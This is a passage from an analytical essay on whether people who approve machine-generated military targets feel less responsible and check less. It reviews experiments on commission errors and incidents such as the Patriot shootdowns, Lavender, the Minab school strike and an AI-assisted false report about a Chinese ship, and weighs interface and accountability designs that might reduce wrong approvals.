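| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar when participants had to use the machine (597 people) and when they could choose whether to use it (801 people), so dishonest people choosing to delegate can't fully explain the difference. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

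That explanation doesn't account for the drop from 95% to 75%, since participants who wrote a rule for every roll had to state the lie explicitly. But they had to decide to lie only once, while those who reported the rolls personally had to decide each time. An officer who approves a batch of targets with one click might have a similar experience.

The interface mattered much more than whether the agent was a machine, which supports Cummings's view that interface design has moral consequences. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines to cheat on the die rolls significantly more than they asked people to. In a tax game, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. Participants' moral emotions showed no clear pattern, so the experiments don't show that people cheated because they felt less guilty or less responsible.

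Delegating also differs from approving. Someone who turns the dial towards profit acts before the machine does and can avoid knowing exactly what it will do. An approver sees a specific proposal, such as a strike on a particular building, and must say yes or no. She cannot claim that she didn't know what she was approving, though she may be able to claim that she didn't know it was wrong. Participants also gained money by cheating, while an approver usually gains nothing from a wrong strike except the time and effort saved by not checking. Turning the dial is more like setting how many civilian deaths the software may accept, as a commander does, than like approving each target.

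*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a similar pattern when people divided money with someone else. Those who involved an AI gave less, and people who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who already planned to give less may have been looking for an excuse.

### Does killing by remote control protect people from distress?

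Distance does not reliably shield drone crews from distress about what they do. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10% to 18% they cite for military personnel returning from deployment.

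*Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health problems per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for pilots of manned aircraft. After adjustment for age, deployments, time in service and earlier problems, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant.

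Neither study isolates the effect of killing. Long shifts can also cause distress, and pilots who fear being grounded may hide their symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues note that medical records put the rate of PTSD among drone operators below 1%, which suggests that studies based on these records miss many cases. The comparison with other pilots is also a weak test of the effect of distance, because a pilot who drops a bomb from several miles up is far from the victims too.

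PTSD also differs from moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral standards. Operators can feel deep guilt without having PTSD, and the reverse, so PTSD rates don't measure how many operators felt responsible for a death.

Still, these studies are evidence against the strong claim that the screen makes operators indifferent. Like the bomber crews' later guilt, they don't rule out a buffer that works only during the decision. They also provide little evidence about automated recommendations, since most of the crews studied worked before software commonly nominated targets.

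### Does any study show the whole chain?

Feeling less responsible, being blamed less by others and checking less are separate outcomes. A commander might excuse an officer because the software recommended the strike, while the officer feels guilty for years. Another officer might feel little responsibility but still check every target because his unit requires it. Cummings's argument holds only if feeling less responsible makes people check less. Blame from others is relevant only if the officer anticipates it when she decides.

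| Evidence | Felt responsibility | Blame for someone else's error | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Asked after the errors | Not measured | Measured |
| Friedman and Millett | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 pilot | Measured | Not measured | No wrong advice given |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Measured in imagined cases | Measured | Not measured |
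| Köbis and colleagues | Moral emotions only, no clear pattern | Not measured | Not measured |

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, reports the closest experiment, in which military cadets and officers again played drone operators. Its scenarios came from a set of 128 that five expert officers had rated for moral difficulty, and the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants who had the AI's advice were more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choices it recommended, and they felt less responsible. The design closely resembles that of the experiment with 36 cadets and officers, so the two papers may describe the same participants.

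People with AI support felt less responsible and approved more wrong strikes, but that does not show that the first caused the second. Suppose that AI support lowers felt responsibility by 6 points, and that each point lost makes someone 0.3 percentage points more likely to approve a wrong strike. The loss of responsibility would then add 1.8 percentage points to wrong approvals. If AI support increased wrong approvals by 15 percentage points in total, the loss of responsibility would account for only about an eighth of the increase. The rest might come from trusting the AI or not looking at the evidence.

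Two further results in the preprint make the connection less certain. Time pressure lowered felt responsibility further but did not make participants follow wrong advice more often. This is weak evidence against a causal link, because time pressure lowered felt responsibility by only about 2.4 points in the experiment with 36 people. At the rate assumed above, that would add less than one percentage point to wrong approvals, far too little for so small a study to detect. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. If they took back some responsibility when they noticed the mistake, moral buffering would be most dangerous when errors are hard to see.

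No published experiment appears to have shown that a machine's advice leads people to make more commission errors by making them feel less responsible. The student experiment on accountability tested only a related effect, by varying whether participants expected to justify themselves to someone else. The cadets instead rated how responsible they felt for a decision, and they could feel less responsible while still expecting a superior to question them.

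## Do the same errors appear in experiments on the use of force?

People also follow wrong recommendations in simulated weapons tasks, but how often they do so depends heavily on the task. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), participants chose enemy targets and the friendly units to engage them. Wrong advice from a decision aid made their choices less accurate.

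The harm was greatest when the aid recommended a specific choice and was generally reliable. The effect of specific recommendations matches the icing experiment, in which command displays did more harm than status displays. Learned carelessness would predict the effect of reliability, since people have less reason to check an aid that has usually been right.

### Redirecting a missile

Cummings studied a similar choice while designing controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy missile that commanders can redirect in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment in which 64 undergraduates decided which missile to send to a newly discovered target. The students first trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz.

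The students worked from a printed table showing which missiles could reach the target and how much time remained to redirect each one. Each student made one decision with the table alone and another with added symbols that ranked the missiles by a computer's estimate of how well they suited the target. For half of the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because its algorithm could not take certain intelligence into account.

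The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). Like the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, they didn't slow down when the recommendation was wrong, so some of them may never have noticed the conflict.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation, because students who received a wrong one also had extra intelligence to consider. Some may have misunderstood that intelligence without giving the computer's advice any special weight. The *p*-value is also doubtful, because it comes from a test for paired answers and the right and wrong recommendations apparently went to different students. Cummings and Guerlain say that the result suggests a bias but does not establish cause and effect.

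They nevertheless left the recommendations out of their next prototype. Its software still identified the missiles that could reach the target, a laborious search with up to 128 in the air, but the operator had to choose among them without help.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had one person supervise four simulated armed drones with one of four levels of automated help. At the highest level, management by exception, the computer carries out its plan unless the operator intervenes. This level performed best on several measures, but the drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. An operator who fails to stop such an attack has not approved it in the usual sense, but the system proceeds as if they had.

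### A robot that gave random advice

The students in the retargeting task chose a weapon for a target that someone else had already selected. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to decide whether to attack at all. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike, so that they would take the simulation seriously.

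In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but not that it would disagree with them in half the rounds regardless of the right answer.

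| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

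When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time or more, so second thoughts alone can't explain the reversals.

The robot's advice was random, but its disagreements were usually wrong. With only two possible answers, it was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. If first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others, about 72% of its disagreements in the first experiment were mistaken. The reversal and accuracy figures then imply that, when it disagreed, participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones, so their own memories still gave them some protection.

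By the same calculation, people in the second experiment reversed 70% of correct answers and 62% of incorrect ones. This is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, in which people were less likely to reverse a correct answer, and is a reason for some caution about the 41.3% in the table.

Most of these reversals were not commission errors in the strict sense, because the symbols had disappeared and participants had only a brief memory to set against the robot's opinion. In the first experiment, those who changed their decision had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believed the robot was more capable had good reason to defer to it, but was mistaken to believe this on so little evidence.

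The robot disagreed often enough that participants could have become suspicious, but 12 rounds gave them little evidence to judge it by. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with them in about four of 12 rounds, and there is about a one-in-six chance that it would disagree in six or more.

The experiments therefore show that people who are unsure will readily defer to a machine, even about whether to kill. They are weaker evidence that people ignore contrary information they can plainly see. They also included no human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a person.

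Participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the people as civilians, so advice to attack had less influence than advice to hold fire. This is mildly reassuring about software that mostly nominates targets. The robot's appearance made little difference. When the advice contradicted their identifications, participants changed 65.1% of them if a machine displayed the advice as text and 67.9% if a humanoid robot spoke it.

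People followed wrong advice much less often in an aircraft-identification task where they could check the evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of checkable trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

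### How does approving a real target differ?

None of these researchers compared their task with real target approval, so any prediction about how the differences affect commission errors is an inference.

In the retargeting experiment, students were given the contrary evidence with the task. An officer may have to open another program or call another unit to find it, which should make commission errors more common. But if she can replay the video, she has an advantage over the participants who worked with the robot, who could not see the symbols again. If no contrary evidence is available, she may approve more wrong targets, but those approvals won't be commission errors.

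Fielded software is probably wrong less often than the robot was. Officers would then likely follow a larger share of its wrong recommendations, as participants did with the more reliable aid in the 2007 targeting experiment. The total number of wrong approvals could still fall. For example, if one system is wrong 20% of the time and officers follow 40% of its wrong recommendations, they make 8 wrong approvals per 100 recommendations. If a better system is wrong 2% of the time and officers follow 80% of its wrong recommendations, they make 1.6. But if the better system also nominates five times as many targets, the number of wrong approvals is the same.

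The time people have to decide varies too much for a single prediction. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, while participants advised by the robot could take as long as they liked. Kahn and colleagues say that in the war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. They also think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess Lavender's targets were probably incorrect.

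More time should reduce commission errors if officers use it to check, and less time should increase them. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, offers some support for the second prediction. Sixteen participants matched Tomahawk missiles to missions, with an automated planner available on request. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds of using the planner, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to more than a tripling. Performance did not fall significantly. The experiment shows that people in a hurry turn to automation, but not that they accept its mistakes, because the planner always produced a workable plan.

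Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Officers may learn more after a strike, but video of a destroyed building does not necessarily show who was inside. Holbrook and colleagues point out that this feedback is worse if officials assume the people killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An officer who learns about her errors should make fewer of them than the participants did, as the Berlin students became more careful after seeing the aid fail.

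An officer also answers to more people than a student in a laboratory does. This should reduce commission errors if her superiors ask what evidence she checked, but increase them if they mainly ask about delays or escaped targets. Shah and Bliss's combat identification task provides tentative evidence of the first effect.

### Would trained staff do better?

Students and online volunteers are arguably poor stand-ins for targeting staff. Officers train for far longer than an hour and a half, know what the weapons do, and may have a lawyer reviewing the strike. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

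The West Point result supports this objection, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the cadets also changed their answers less often overall, so some of the difference may reflect a general reluctance to switch. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so military training is only one possible explanation.

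More experienced soldiers also seem more independent. In *Leading the Convoy*, 29 members of US special operations forces and 126 undergraduates chose a route for a convoy. A human adviser and an automated tool recommended different routes, and a third route had no recommendation. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the undergraduates to choose the third route. They also relied less on the automated tool, but that difference wasn't significant. The study compared whose advice people took, so it doesn't show that the soldiers chose better routes.

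Military staff can still lose track of their priorities. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, tested 42 Navy personnel on a Tactical Tomahawk simulation. The researchers repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles came first and answering chat messages last, yet many answered all their messages before attending to urgent retargeting. Those who did tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), though partly because the score itself included decision time. These errors came from distraction rather than trust in a wrong recommendation, but an officer busy with messages also has less attention left for a cross-check.

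Experience can also teach people to rely on automation. One participant in Boussemart and colleagues' experiment was a US Air Force officer who had long used a computer to plan flights. He said that his training had taught him to trust the automation, and he accepted its plans as good enough. This was reasonable because the planner's output never broke the rules, but the same habit would be dangerous with software that sometimes selects the wrong building. The airline pilots who all shut down an engine after a false fire message were also well trained.

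None of these experiments included a legal review, so its effect on commission errors can only be inferred. A lawyer who asks how the unit identified the building could expose a wrong recommendation before anyone acts on it. But a lawyer who accepts the identification and considers only whether the strike would be lawful could approve an attack on a clinic that everyone involved believes is a command post.

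## What do real military incidents show about approving machine output?

In the five cases below, military staff acted on what they took to be real threats or targets, whereas participants in simulated targeting tasks know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Comparing these cases with the experiments requires knowing what the machine indicated, what evidence contradicted it, how long the approver had to decide, and who was held accountable for the decision afterwards, but public accounts rarely cover all four.

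| Incident | What the machine indicated | Evidence against it | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Correctly, that an aircraft was climbing | None, because the reading was right | Under four minutes |
| Patriot, 2003 | Wrongly, that friendly aircraft were missiles | Partly out of reach | About a minute in one case |
| Lavender, from 2023 | That certain people were militants, wrongly about 10% of the time according to some officers | Unknown | About 20 seconds according to some officers, but disputed |
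| School in Minab, 2026 | Reportedly, that the site was a military target to attack | Public web pages and satellite images | Unknown |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Wrongly, that the cargo included nuclear weapons components | The underlying intelligence | Unknown |

### A crew that misread correct data

In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had AEGIS, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides defensive missiles towards them. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, but Kahn and colleagues write in a 2024 Georgetown policy brief that AEGIS had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft.

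The shootdown is therefore a poor example of a commission error. The crew did not follow a wrong recommendation, and if they had taken in the altitude readings, they would have had a strong reason to hold fire. Their mistake is closer to that of the airline pilots who remembered signs of a fire when there had been none. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, since they were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

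Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation. That would fit if the crew saw the correct reading and distrusted it, but Kahn and colleagues also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, the problem was attention rather than distrust, and teaching the crew to be more sceptical of the machine would not have helped.

The official investigation found that the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The United States disciplined nobody in the crew. In 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

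### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a better example. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system had classified the aircraft as missiles. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the friendly-fire incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which it could not fire without a person's confirmation. In those cases, a person approved firing on an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

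It is less clear that the crews had evidence against the classification. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew therefore made a commission error by Kahn and colleagues' looser definition, but perhaps not by the stricter one, which requires that the crew could have accessed contrary evidence.

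Trusting the system's classifications was especially risky because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. If 4,000 friendly aircraft flew past for every enemy missile, and the system recognised every missile but mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, about 29% of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. A crew who expect to die if the missile is real might reasonably fire even at those odds. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who decided what the crew would see and how they would train.

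The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board described a series of human and machine failures and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Critics also faulted the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also gave operators reason to trust it.

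### Did the Navy's approach work better?

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS because the two systems can do nearly the same things. Both can identify aircraft automatically or let people do it manually. Both can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire on their own unless a person stops them.

The Army preferred the automatic mode, while the Navy had several officers and enlisted sailors identify each track, even when AEGIS could do so alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. It also told sailors that their duties required "total commitment", which resembles the reminders of responsibility that organisations give approvers.

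The comparison shows that two organisations can give approvers very different jobs with similar technology, but it doesn't show which approach causes fewer wrongful shootdowns. The counts of two Patriot shootdowns and one by the Vincennes mean little without the number of aircraft each service had to identify. According to Army guidance, crews have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles, which gave the Army a reason for its preference. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may not reflect how that crew had trained.

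Even under the Navy's approach, a crew who could not get the correct identification signal had to assume that the contact was an enemy if there was no time to send aircraft to look, according to the manual. A silent radio would then count against an airliner even if the ship's own equipment was at fault. Involving more people doesn't help much if the procedure requires them all to make the same assumption.

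### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

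That check would catch very few errors. The officer might notice a woman's voice if the software was tracking a phone that a militant had given to his sister, but the check would not reveal the error if he had given it to his brother.

Completing 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish the ten-minute reviews in 39 days. A target's location can change within minutes, but an analyst can check in advance whether someone belongs to an armed group. So if the officers' account is right, the brief reviews were largely their commanders' choice.

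The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account of what the software did. The two accounts of the reviews are easier to reconcile, because the military described its rules while the officers described what they did, and an officer can comply with a rule that requires an examination by making a very short one.

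Researchers disagree about whether the reviews were so short, and Israel does not appear to have published logs that would settle this. There is also no clear public evidence of how often the officers had access to contrary information, or that anyone has been held accountable for approving a wrong target.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

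The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. American records still listed the building as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

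### What part did AI play?

The Pentagon has not answered this question publicly. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Early reporting blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They said the analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

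A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, gives AI a larger role. People who had taken part in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, used the outdated record and recommended attacking the site on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the strike. It's unclear how much difference the software made. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on an American target list for years, so planners might have chosen the school without Maven. But they might have looked more closely if they had spent hours building the list by hand.

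The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Neither report establishes whether or how Claude contributed to the choice of the school.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That fits Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human process, but it was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It also doesn't show whether that person checked anything.

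### Could anyone have caught it?

The school had its own website, was active on social media, and appeared in Iranian business listings. An approver who searched online could probably have discovered the mistake. The 2019 note was much harder to find because it was in a tool that commanders did not see. The strike therefore looks like a commission error if the approvers had the time and responsibility to search, and like a common-cause error if they only had the official record and old images.

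Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes, but it's unclear whether anyone did at Minab. The Decoder describes separate, optional target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It's also unclear whether this happened, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

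A ten-minute search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. A large command could staff that, but Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* cites an NPR report that Central Command had only one person assigned to preventing civilian casualties when the war began. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike.

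The military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could have caught this error by comparing the target with public maps, which are independent of the military's records, but it would have confirmed the error if it had checked only the official database.

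### Who has answered for Minab?

By late October 2026, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, an officer from outside the command submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command had held on to it since. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, but that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

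Some inquiries take months, and the military may have questioned the approvers in private. Still, because of the delay, other approvers have seen neither an official account of which check would have revealed the error nor a public explanation of why nobody did it. Both seem to make people more careful.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes the fifth case. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship.

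*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

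The analyst may have made a commission error, but it is unclear whether the intelligence the analyst had plainly contradicted the chatbot. The officers who received the report may not have known that there was any machine output to check, because the report looked like a colleague's work. Warning them about automation bias would have done little good unless the report also disclosed how the analyst had produced it.

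The officials caught the mistake by going back to the evidence behind the report. A reviewer who checked only whether the report was clear and complete would probably have passed it, since AI had put it into the usual format. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the decision to check the evidence may have depended on one person's initiative.

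The evidence for this case comes from four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It's also unclear who ordered the closer look, how long it took, and whether anyone was held accountable for the false report.

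### What can incidents establish?

The Patriot shootdowns show that people with live weapons sometimes confirm a machine's wrong classification, so the problem is not limited to students with nothing at stake. The Minab and Chinese ship incidents show that an error can enter long before the final approval, and that the last person to approve may see only a tidied version of it.

Incidents can't show how often approvers make these errors. Suppose two units each receive 100 wrong recommendations. One rejects 95 of them and the other rejects 50. If reporters learn of one wrongful strike by each unit, the two will look equally careless. Correct rejections seldom become public, and we know about the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to CNN months later.

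Incidents alone cannot show whether automation makes strikes more or less accurate. Software can lower the error rate and still cause more wrongful strikes by nominating more targets, so a critic who counts wrongful strikes and a defender who cites the error rate could both have their facts right.

Hindsight also makes contrary evidence look easier to find than it was. The school's website was clearly relevant after the strike on Minab, but beforehand it was one web page about one of perhaps 1,000 targets. That doesn't excuse a failure to search, but an investigator who already knows the answer can easily underestimate how long the search would have taken.

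The incidents provide the least evidence about how responsible the approvers felt. The official findings on the Vincennes and Patriot mostly concern what crews saw and did and how they had trained. Bloomberg's sources described too much confidence in Maven, which concerns trust rather than responsibility. One of the officers who spoke to +972 came closest to direct testimony when he said that he had contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". He may have been describing a moral buffer, in which the software made him feel that the decision was not his. Or he may have felt fully responsible and meant that nobody can judge a target properly in 20 seconds.

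## How could an approval step make reviewers feel answerable without scapegoating them?

Making an officer sign for a target after 20 seconds doesn't help her judge it. If the experiments are right, she would need to know before she starts that someone who wants accuracy rather than speed will ask how she reached her decision. She would also need time to check and a source of evidence that the software hasn't used. Her unit would have to audit what she accepts as well as what she refuses.

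Most of these conditions come from Lerner and Tetlock's review and from the student experiment in which people held accountable for speed checked less. No experiment appears to have tested all the conditions together, and one test of the first had discouraging results.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports the hiring experiment in which telling people they were responsible did not make them check more. The researchers told 32 participants that the law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. So the result can't be due to a failure to ask for explanations.

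In the first task, participants who read the responsibility message opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information about the candidates. Those given only general information opened 8.3, and those warned that such systems make errors opened 15.2. Only the group warned about errors differed significantly from the group given general information. The data are compatible with the responsibility message having an effect anywhere from about four fewer pages to eight more. Both messages told people to check, so the reason given for checking may have mattered more than the instruction itself.

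People who had read about their responsibility also agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for people given general information). An organisation relying on a survey would have concluded that the message worked. But participants did not know who would question them or what a good answer would contain. A better briefing would name the person who will question them and describe the mistakes this software tends to make.

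### The same approver with and without a quota

Suppose software nominates a warehouse as an arms depot because trucks arrive there before dawn, and the approver has a quota of 30 targets an hour, which gives her two minutes for each. She opens the video, sees the trucks and approves the strike. She has checked only the evidence the software had already used.

Now suppose her commander drops the quota. Before approving a target, she must write down the strongest evidence against it, where she found it and why it doesn't change her mind. The video of the trucks won't help her with that, so she looks at a public map, which lists the building as a bakery. Bakeries also get deliveries before dawn. She refuses the target, or asks someone to watch the building for longer.

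Suppose 30 of every 300 nominations are wrong. With the quota, she catches 20% of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the correct ones. With the written requirement, she spends eight minutes on each nomination, catches 70% of the wrong ones and refuses 10% of the correct ones.

| For 300 nominations | Quota | Written contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong targets approved | 24 | 9 |
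| Correct targets refused | 5 | 27 |

The written requirement prevents 15 wrong approvals, but it takes 30 more hours and loses about 22 valid targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the targets are, since an arms depot will probably still be there tomorrow but a rocket launcher may fire tonight.

If the commander adds the form but keeps the quota, the approver has two minutes to do a job that takes eight. She will probably type "none found" 30 times an hour, and the log will contain 300 checks she never made.

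Writing down contrary evidence is the least tested step. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Recommender* (2024), which compared an AI that recommended answers with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate made people less likely to rely on the AI, both when they shouldn't and when they should. The example assumes the same trade-off. However, the AI supplied the objections in that experiment, and an approver who has to find her own might search harder or just write something trivial. Dropping a quota and auditing both kinds of decision are also untested among people who approve strikes.

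### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An interface can also hide the recommendation until the approver has made her own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

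The researchers compared three "forcing" designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. One forcing design made participants choose before they saw the AI's answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
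| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced errors when the AI was wrong, although people made even fewer errors on those questions without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies the designs lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Deciding first was not significantly better than waiting or asking for the answer, so pausing may help as much as committing to an answer. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction might reject them.

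A first judgement also helps little if people abandon it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

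The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% then gave the correct answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Someone approving a strike has no middle option, so the experiment can't show what those 32 would have done in that position.

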